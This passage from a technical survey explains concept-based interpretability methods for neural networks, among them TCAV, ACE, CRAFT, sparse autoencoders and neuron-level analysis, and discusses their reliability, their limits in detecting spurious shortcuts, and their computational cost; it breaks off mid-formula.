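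These precautions assume an honest analyst. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that someone can manipulate a concept set to make an important concept seem irrelevant or an irrelevant one seem important. Anyone relying on someone else's score should therefore ask for the concept pictures and, if possible, repeat the analysis with their own.

### Concepts nobody thought to test

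Even a reliable score covers only the concept the analyst chose. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third neuron that responds to a label printed on the picture, and the zebra logit is now a1 × a2 + 5 × a3. A label with a3 = 1 raises the logit by 5, which is more than the earlier logit of any of the four zebras. But the CAV for stripes is still (1, 0, 0) and the sensitivity along it is still a2, so the score for stripes is still 0.75, and the analyst couldn't detect the label's influence from it.

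Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with networks that had learned a known shortcut. Their team included Been Kim, the lead author of the original TCAV paper. They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the age of the bones, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In the training data, they added one of three signals to the pictures of a single class:

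- a hospital tag,
- a pattern of stripes,
- a blurred background.

They then checked that each network relied on its signal. They took pictures that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share it now assigned to that class. If the share was above 85%, they treated the network as relying on the signal. For comparison, they trained normal networks in which the share was below 10% for every signal and class. This check is more direct than the accuracy test in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, because it measures what adding the signal does to each prediction.

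When the researchers included the planted signal among the concepts, the TCAV scores revealed the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When they used only ordinary concepts, such as clinical signs, the scores of the normal networks and the networks with a shortcut did not differ significantly for any of the three signals. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but an analyst would have had no clear warning of the shortcut. TCAV did avoid false alarms on the normal networks, whereas saliency maps often highlighted the added signal even when the network didn't use it.

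A study with 200 people tested whether the explanations helped in practice. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Model with shortcut, not warned | Model with shortcut, warned |
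|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the model with a shortcut. Without a warning, the median rating with TCAV fell from 4 for the normal model to 3 for the one with a shortcut, so the explanations may have made people more cautious. But a rating of 3 is neutral and wouldn't stop a hospital from using the model. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. People who were warned and saw only predictions rated the model with a shortcut higher than the normal one, which probably reflects noise or a difference in how the predictions looked.

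Adebayo and colleagues conclude that analysts can use TCAV to confirm a visible shortcut they already suspect. At the hospital, someone therefore has to think of the camera type, the tag or the ruler before TCAV can test it. The blur also shows that thinking of the right concept may not be enough.

A reply later that year changed the diagnosis more than the practical advice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used explanations from 70 networks in each group to train a classifier to tell which group an explanation came from. They then measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 in each group, where guessing would give 0.5.

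The pictures were simple computer-drawn shapes from two collections, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The concept method was not TCAV but Concept Model Extraction, which predicts concepts from a network's activations. The classifier's accuracy was:

| Explanation | First collection (dSprites) | Second collection (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
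| Influential training pictures | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Predicted concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

All the explanations therefore contained some information about the shortcut, although predicted concepts did worst in five of the six comparisons. Some information was present even in pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes, where the classifier reached 0.56 to 0.65 with predicted concepts. Learning a shortcut thus seems to change how a network represents other things, an effect that the example with the third neuron leaves out.

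An analyst would find it hard to use this information. The classifier had learned from 140 networks that someone had already sorted by whether they relied on that shortcut. The hospital has only one network and no list of its shortcuts. Cardozo and colleagues show that the failure is partly due to how people read explanations, so better tools for reading them might help. Until such tools exist, the analyst needs either a suspected shortcut to test or a method that extracts candidate concepts from the model.

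## Concepts extracted from the model instead of chosen by the analyst

An extraction method searches a trained model's activations for recurring patterns, which people then interpret. Because the analyst doesn't choose the concepts beforehand, the method may find one that nobody thought to test for, such as a hospital tag. The drawback is that the analyst can't choose to test a particular concept, since the method may not find it. The usual argument for extraction is that concepts taken from the model should describe it more faithfully than concepts chosen by an analyst.

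### Clusters of image segments

In 2019, Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and Kim introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanation, or ACE. Kim had led the work on TCAV, and ACE keeps the TCAV score but replaces the analyst's concept sets with clusters:

1. Take pictures of one class, such as zebras, and cut each one into segments of similar colour and texture. Do this at several scales, so that the segments range from small patches to large parts of the picture.
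2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a normal picture, run it through the network, and record a layer's activations.
3. Group the segments into clusters with similar activations, and discard segments that fit their cluster poorly.
4. Use each cluster as a concept set, make a CAV from it, and compute its TCAV score for the class.

For zebras, one cluster might contain patches of stripes, another grass and another hooves. The scores then rank the clusters. In pictures of basketball, for example, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball.

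The segments come from pictures of the class itself, so the analyst doesn't define "striped" with close-ups of fabric and then apply it to animals in a field. However, an enlarged patch on a blank background is also unlike anything in the training data. The method can only find concepts that fit inside a segment. A printed tag would probably form its own cluster, but a blurred background would not, because the blur is spread across all the background segments, which also show grass, sky or a wall.

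ACE's last step is to compute a TCAV score, so it has the same problems as TCAV. For example, a concept whose effect is saturated gets a score of 0 whether an analyst or a clustering algorithm chose it.

### Measuring what the concepts leave out

A list of high-scoring clusters may account for only a small part of what the model does. Yeh and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed a completeness score for a whole set of concepts:

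completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

A small trained network turns the concept values back into activations, and the rest of the frozen model makes predictions from them. Completeness is the accuracy of these predictions divided by the accuracy of the original model, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. If the original model is right 90% of the time, the predictions from concepts 70% and guessing 10%, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75.

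They also search for concepts that maximise this score. A high score alone doesn't make concepts meaningful, since a random rotation of the activations loses no information. So they reward each concept vector for lying close to the image patches that match it best, and penalise vectors that resemble each other. They use the Shapley value to divide the completeness score among the concepts, much as SAGE divides a fall in error among inputs.

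The score compares answers predicted from the concepts with the correct labels, not with the model's own answers, so it doesn't show whether the concepts lead to different mistakes from the model's. Completeness also remains hard to achieve. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as nontrivial for methods that cluster activations.

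### Concepts as parts that add up

Clustering puts each segment in a single group, although a patch of a photograph can show both stripes and grass. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, lets every patch contain several concepts in different amounts. It cuts patches from pictures that the model assigns to one class, records their activations, and splits the resulting table of numbers in two:

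A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of A holds the activations of one patch. Each column of W is a concept, written as a pattern of activations, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a patch. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to make them look like parts of a picture.

In a layer with two neurons, the concepts might be (2, 1) and (1, 2). A patch with activations of (4, 5) contains one unit of the first concept and two of the second, since (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 5). A patch with (5, 4) contains two units of the first and one of the second.

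CRAFT then varies the amounts of the concepts and measures each one's total index, which is how much the model's output still varies, on average, when the other concepts are held fixed. Borgonovo and colleagues relate this index to permutation importance. The changes tested are larger than the tiny step used to compute a TCAV score. If a concept seems to mix several things, the analyst can take the patches that contain it and factorise their activations again in an earlier layer.

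But the activations don't determine a unique set of concepts. The patches (4, 5) and (5, 4) could equally well consist of the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), in amounts of 4 and 5 for the first patch and 5 and 4 for the second. Both sets of concepts rebuild the activations perfectly, and both contain two concepts. The analyst also has to choose the layer, the number of concepts and how to cut up the pictures. The analyst therefore still has some of the freedom that made TCAV scores hard to trust, though these choices are harder to see than a folder of hand-picked photographs.

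### How a sparse autoencoder works

CRAFT usually explains one class with a few dozen concepts, while a sparse autoencoder can learn thousands from a whole dataset. The best-known early example is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features.

The method rests on two hypotheses, which Anthropic's researchers set out in their study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet (Transformer Circuits Thread). The first is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activations. TCAV also relies on this. The second, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Concepts that rarely occur together can share neurons without much confusion. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated things, and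 an analyst who looked at neurons one by one would struggle to tell what each represents.

De Santis and colleagues use the standard design, which has an encoder and a decoder:

h = max(0, W_E (a − b) + c)

â = W_D h + b

Here *a* is the activation vector, W_E and W_D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt vector â. A feature therefore consists of a learned rule for when it is active and a direction, which the analyst can use much like a CAV.

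Training minimises this loss over the dataset:

loss = the average of [the squared distance between a and â + λ × the sum of the entries of h]

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features, with λ as its weight. For example, an autoencoder with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly by using the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone at strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

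The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. If the third feature has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495. The total of 0.4975 is lower than 0.5, so training prefers the less accurate version. (This assumes directions of length 1. Otherwise training could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

Small errors in the activations can make a language model's predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. It also criticised how researchers reported the damage.

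A common measure is the share of the loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations to 0. Setting them all to 0 damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the model's loss is 2 with its own activations, 10 with zeros and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the share recovered is 1 − 0.5/8, or about 94%. But the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word, so an increase from 2 to 2.5 means that this probability typically fell from about 14% to 8%.

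Autoencoders find features that look meaningful even in language models with random parameters, so such features aren't necessarily something the model learned. One possible reason is that the text already has this structure and random layers largely preserve it. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual average scores often don't show whether an autoencoder has found them.

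### The analyst's choice returns with the name

Extracted clusters and features have no names. To tell a doctor what the model relies on, someone has to look at the examples that activate a feature most strongly and decide what they have in common. The name they choose may not fit the feature's vector, just as the vector TCAV finds for a named concept may not fit that concept.

The name given to an extracted concept can depend on which examples someone looked at. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called this an interpretability illusion. They collected the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated neurons and other directions in the language model BERT. A direction's top sentences within one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset often shared a different one. A researcher who used only one dataset would have confidently chosen a wrong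 name, or at least one that described only part of the pattern.

One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. An analyst would label it "cat faces" from a collection of animal photographs and "car fronts" from a collection of street scenes, and neither label would predict the neuron's behaviour in the other collection.

People increasingly use AI models to name the extracted concepts. De Santis and colleagues give GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant area highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the pictures that don't activate it closely resemble those that do, so a vague name such as "bird" would not distinguish the two groups. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) likewise uses a multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, to summarise the images with the highest scores.

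The naming procedure can affect these names. Some of the names GPT-4.1 produced for harmless moles were about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole had altered the picture slightly and that GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to that change. They write that a name is "only a hypothesis" about what a feature does.

A good description of what activates a unit may still miss how the unit affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 that adds the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. "Adds the word John" is a more useful label for claims about the model's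 output.

### Choosing the names first

One answer to these problems is to decide on the names before extracting anything. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, start from the same factorisation as CRAFT but fix one half of it in advance. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for 25 visual concepts that might help identify a class. For cats, these might include "pointy ears" and "whiskers". Remove near-duplicates and any phrase that contains the class name.
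2. Lay a grid over each training picture, typically 7 by 7. Draw a small red circle at one position at a time and use CLIP to measure how well the marked picture matches each phrase.
3. Put these measurements in a table S, and find the non-negative patterns W that best rebuild the network's activations as S Wᵀ.
4. For a new picture, keep W fixed and work out how much of each pattern its activations contain.

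The network never changes. To test the concepts, the researchers added them back to the activations one at a time, most important first, and measured how quickly the original prediction returned. They also removed the concepts and measured how quickly the prediction failed. A higher score on either test means the concepts matter more to the prediction. They compared their method with CRAFT and two other factorisation methods, ICE and FACE. FACE also adjusts its concepts so that the rebuilt activations give nearly the same class probabilities as the originals.

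| Method | Concepts named in advance? | Insertion, everyday photographs | Deletion, everyday photographs | Deletion, photographs of the retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 |

The test was fairly broad, covering 500 classes of everyday photographs, and it suggests that named concepts can matter to a prediction about as much as unnamed ones. The retinal result is especially relevant to the hospital. The concepts in that test included "bright exudate flecks", and deleting the named concepts did more damage than deleting the concepts from any competing method.

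Akash and colleagues argue that the names also help to find better concepts. Their method's deletion score was 0.902 when CLIP fixed the amounts but 0.507 when the method learned them, so fixing the amounts greatly improves this factorisation. However, FACE scored higher, at 0.939, without any help from language, and CRAFT scored 0.808.

The scores also don't measure whether the names are right. If someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the patterns had been learned, every insertion and deletion score would stay the same. Evidence for the names has to come from other sources, such as the researchers' pictures of electric guitars, in which "maple neck" appears on the neck each time. CLIP's errors could still shift a pattern away from its name, as they shifted the concept vectors in Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests.

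Naming concepts first limits the method to those that the language model proposed. The method gives low weight to proposals that don't help to rebuild the activations, which is an advantage over a fixed list. But a language model prompted for signs of eye disease is unlikely to produce "old type of camera" or "hospital tag". The hospital would therefore be much less likely to find concepts it didn't expect, and the chance of finding them is what made extraction attractive.

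### Building a new model from extracted concepts

De Santis and colleagues, who work at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, keep the element of surprise by extracting first and naming later. They don't trust the names enough to attach them to the autoencoder's features and stop there. Instead, they use each name to create new training labels:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished image network, and remove features that are almost never active.
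2. Have GPT-4.1 name each remaining feature, and merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
3. For each name, have GPT-4.1 check up to about 1,000 pictures for the concept. About half of the pictures activate the feature.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels from the frozen network's activations.
5. Train a final classifier that receives only the predicted concepts, with a penalty on its weights.

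The result is a kind of post-hoc concept bottleneck model, so it explains its own predictions rather than those of the original network. It still offers one of the best comparisons between concepts extracted from the network and concepts from outside it, because the methods it is compared with are also bottleneck models and mostly take their concepts from a language model.

Such a comparison is fair only if every model uses a similar number of concepts. The earlier experiments with random vectors showed that a large enough set of meaningless concepts can carry almost everything in the activations. De Santis and colleagues therefore count the concepts that matter to each decision. They multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and find the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up 95% of the total. With contributions of 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total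 is 10 and the four largest add up to 9.5, so the count is 4.

In the main comparison, this count averages five over all pictures and classes. Five is not a limit on each prediction, and the remaining 5% of the contributions may come from many more concepts. The models' accuracies were:

| Pictures | Original network | Concepts extracted from the network | Best model with concepts from a language model |
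|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions (7 types) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday photographs (1,000 classes) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Extracted concepts clearly preserve more of the network's accuracy when explanations must be short. They were also easier to predict. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, the extracted bird concepts scored 90.0% and the language model's scored 62.0%. Some of the language model's concepts for skin lesions were impossible to predict, such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

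Part of the difference may come from the labels. In this test, GPT-4.1 labelled the extracted concepts, while the object detector Grounding DINO labelled the ones they were compared with. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may be better at labelling, particularly with medical pictures. Each model also had to predict only its own concepts, so the test doesn't show which concepts were closer to the truth.

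In a further check, the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words. The real concepts gave better accuracy with three to five concepts per decision, but about the same accuracy as the random words with ten or more. So the names carry some information when the explanation is short, but accuracy is very weak evidence of this when the explanation is long. They also point out that the step from activations to named concepts remains a black box. For example, a value called "indicator lights" might respond to something that usually appears beside them.

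Researchers can test how a concept affects the bottleneck model's diagnosis by changing that concept's value. In one photograph, the model wrongly diagnosed a type of skin cancer because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to 0 corrected the diagnosis. This is good evidence about the bottleneck model, but the original network would need its own test.

### Extracted features against labelled examples

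Extraction has done poorly when the analyst already knows which concept to look for. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts in two versions of the language model Gemma 2 and for steering the model towards them. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. One of the best detectors was the difference between the model's average activations on examples with and without the concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every other method tested.

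The comparison partly tested the published descriptions of the autoencoder features, because the concepts came from those descriptions and each feature had to detect what its description named. Detection improved a great deal when the researchers instead picked features by how well they separated labelled examples, so many features were evidently more useful than their descriptions suggested. But picking features this way requires the same labelled examples as a CAV, and an analyst who has those can calculate the difference of averages without an autoencoder.

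Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, which they made harder in ways that might favour ready-made features: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features sometimes performed best on a single task, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. The features also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations in the data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

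*Methodological disaster zone*, an essay from Stanford, links the AxBench result to a broader complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis. The complaint is fair for tasks where someone can supply examples. Both comparisons are weaker evidence about how well the methods discover new concepts, because a benchmark can only score a search for concepts its designers already know.

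### Whether single neurons are already legible

The case for autoencoders depends on individual neurons responding to several unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that they mostly don't. He had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of the 2020 work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. That neuron is in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which was one of the networks in the original TCAV experiments.

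Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. An imaginative person could find a phrase that covers almost any pair of things, including cats and cars. The V-shape label has stronger support because it also implies that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames, a prediction that could have turned out to be wrong.

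His broader explanation is that a neuron starts with one concept and branches into related ones during training. For example, one neuron in a language model began by responding to the letters "iy". It later responded to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the step between them.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates,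 more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines.

In 2023, his earlier project judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Better tools and a different standard both contribute to the change, so Zvi Mowshowitz says in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

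Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does will ever guarantee understanding all of it, because the neuron might play a different part in combination with others. This objection matters most for safety, where a rare case that the label leaves out may be the most important one.

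Goodfire's companion paper replaces some of these judgements with experiments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They set the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to 0 on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and the researchers tested how well another model could use them:

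- It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could predict the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting these predictions in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It could write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The second result is the most informative because it connects a description to the model's output. Random text is an easy comparison. The researchers describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and the label "Colorado" would probably pass the first test despite missing the tornadoes. They accept that some neurons respond to a mix of concepts. Cammarata also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check.

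Research from outside the company partly supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made from neurons need no more units than those made from autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that each neuron represents only one concept, since the "John" neuron adds the same word in two contexts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron may hold only a small part of a concept.

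If neurons are readable, an analyst can study the original network directly, without reconstruction error or a second network that needs checking. The names given to neurons still need testing, and labelled examples still have an advantage for concepts known in advance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors. The detectors did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more useful when nobody knew what to look for, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

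## What the methods cost

Explaining a finished model saves the cost of training a new one, but other expenses remain:

- *Access.* The hospital owns its network's files. An outside auditor who can only send queries may not get them at any price.
- *Labelled examples.* Someone has to find photographs that show aneurysms, and a doctor has to confirm them.
- *Computation.* The analyst has to run the model many times.
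- *Auxiliary training.* Some methods need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder.
- *People's time.* People choose concepts, name features and interpret results.
- *Checks.* Making a result credible takes more examples, computation and sometimes training.

TCAV needs carefully chosen examples but fairly little computation. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels but can take an enormous amount of computation.

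### What TCAV computes

Suppose the hospital tests 20 concepts at 5 layers, with the 500 runs for each concept and layer that Kim and colleagues typically used. It must then train 20 × 5 × 500 = 50,000 linear classifiers, one for each CAV.

The network itself runs less often, because one forward run of a picture gives its activations at all five layers. With 60 pictures per concept and 500 separate random batches of 60, the analyst runs the network on 1,200 concept pictures and 30,000 random ones. Each class picture needs one forward and one backward run, which together give its gradients at all five layers. These gradients don't depend on the concept, so the analyst reuses them for every CAV. With 100 pictures of the class, the total is 31,300 forward runs and 100 backward runs. A second class would need only its own gradients, since the CAVs stay the same.

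Most of the forward runs are for random pictures, which Schnoor and colleagues point out are typically easy to obtain. The analyst could draw overlapping batches from a pool of 1,000 pictures instead of 30,000, but the batches would no longer be independent. With α-TCAV, the analyst needs only one CAV per concept and layer, or 100 in total.

Storing activations can also be a problem. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations per picture, so storing them for 30,000 pictures takes about 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The corresponding layer of EVA-02-L/14, a newer image network, has 1,049,600 activations per picture and would take about 126 gigabytes.

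### A faster way to compute the vectors

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the classifier with an average:

v = the average of (a − m) over the concept pictures, scaled to a length of 1

Here *a* is a picture's activation vector, and *m* is the average activation vector over the concept and random pictures together. In the two-neuron network, with equal numbers of striped and random pictures, *m* is (2, 1), halfway between the striped average of (3, 1) and the random average of (1, 1), so the vector is again (1, 0).

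The overall average m lies on the line between the random average and the concept average, so the direction from m to the concept average is the same as the direction from the random average to the concept average. FastCAV therefore gives the same direction as the difference of averages that Pahde and colleagues recommend, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

FastCAV is faster than the usual classifier training because it goes through the activations once rather than repeatedly. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that it was on average 46.4 times, and up to 63.6 times, faster than a support vector machine. These ratios match their measurements at the layer just before the classifier in eight image networks. The ratios are more useful than the times in seconds because the times differ by a factor of tens or hundreds between two of the paper's comparisons of the same networks.

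The speed-up applies only to computing the vectors, so the 31,300 forward runs take as long as before. If training classifiers took 90% of the time and became 46 times faster, the whole analysis would be about 8 times faster.

FastCAV matches a support vector machine exactly only under strong assumptions. The activations of each set must form a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction, and every picture must be a support vector, meaning it helps determine the classifier's boundary. In the seven networks for which the paper reports this, 52% to 88% of the concept pictures and 79% to nearly 100% of the random ones were support vectors. The clouds are also unlikely to be perfectly round, because variation in brightness, for instance, stretches both of them in one direction.

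In practice, FastCAV and the support vector machine usually agreed fairly well. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.81 to 0.90. Their accuracy at recognising the concept differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases. But in one layer of a vision transformer, the support vector machine was 95% accurate and FastCAV only 55%, so an analyst should still check the accuracy for each concept. On chest X-rays, FastCAV was about as accurate as a support vector machine (0.72 and 0.71) and roughly 70 times faster.

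CAVs that take less compute make larger studies possible. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 rounds and computed CAVs for textures after every round, at four layers and with 100 random sets. For all 48 textures in their picture collection, that would be about 1.7 million vectors. However, the method doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, and they recommend at least 60 pictures per concept.

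### Shuffling inputs and sharing credit

Permutation importance needs no training, but with 100 features, 10 repeats of each shuffle and 10,000 rows, it needs 100 × 10 × 10,000 = 10 million predictions. At 10 milliseconds per prediction, this would take about 28 hours on one machine. A customer renting the model at a hypothetical price of $0.001 per query would pay $10,000. Averaging over every possible pairing of rows, as Fisher and colleagues' definition does, would take about 10 billion predictions.

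SAGE takes more computation because its scores involve every possible set of features. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets, but with 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion predictions per second, one prediction for each set would take about 40 trillion years. Analysts therefore sample random orders of the features. If they sample 10,000 orders of 100 features and average over 50 plausible sets of values for the missing features at each step, they need 50 million predictions, five times as many as for permutation importance. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many predictions.

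The total index that CRAFT uses to rank concepts also takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) computed it for networks with at least 8,192 concepts per layer. CRAFT usually repeats the calculation with 32 sets of random changes, but they could manage only 4. That still took more than 32,000 forward runs per picture, or about 13 million for the 400 pictures in their test. By contrast, one forward and one backward run give a gradient for every concept at once, though the gradient shows only the effect of tiny changes.

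### Who pays for a sparse autoencoder

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a large collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. A well-funded research group can afford to train a single autoencoder. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that rate, training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

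Storing the activations is harder. For one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). If they aren't stored, the language model has to be run again each time someone trains another autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

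Gemma Scope trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of two models, and in a few layers of a third. It released more than 2,000 autoencoders, including versions with different numbers of active features. The project took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. Autoencoders that span several layers account for part of this, because their decoders link every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers quadruples the number of parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in the technical paper that they kept the growth in computation roughly linear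 with software that takes advantage of inactive features. They also initialized the multi-layer autoencoders from trained single-layer ones.

Google released both collections under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so it pays for the training once and other researchers get the autoencoders free. This helps academic groups a lot, because the cost of training a comprehensive collection limits research outside industry, according to Lieberum and colleagues. Users still pay to run the language model and to test what they find.

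They also depend on what the developer chose to train and document. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used released autoencoders for three language models, but reported no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Transcoders are related networks that imitate part of a layer's computation. The developers of Qwen Scope, a collection for the Qwen models, filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the exact limit, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median.

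The hospital can't reuse a shared autoencoder, because nobody has released one for its private retinal network. But training one would probably take far fewer resources than Gemma Scope did. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues limited the activations for each of their image autoencoders to 170 gigabytes by sampling only some positions in each picture, favoring those that contributed most to the prediction.

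Interpreting the features also takes time. Gemma Scope contains over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 250 years to name them all. Automated naming is the only realistic option at this scale, and people can then check a sample of the names.

### The price of building for interpretability

The hospital could instead build an interpretable model from the start. A concept bottleneck model would need concept labels for the training pictures. Labelling 30,000 photographs for 20 signs would take a doctor 600,000 yes-or-no judgements, or about 830 hours at five seconds each. TCAV needs only 1,200 labelled pictures for the same 20 signs, which would take less than two hours to label if suitable pictures are easy to find.

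FaCT avoids concept labels altogether. It combines a sparse autoencoder with a B-cos network, a type of network whose output is always a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on those inputs. A B-cos unit computes:

output = (w · x) × |cosine of the angle between w and x|^(B − 1)

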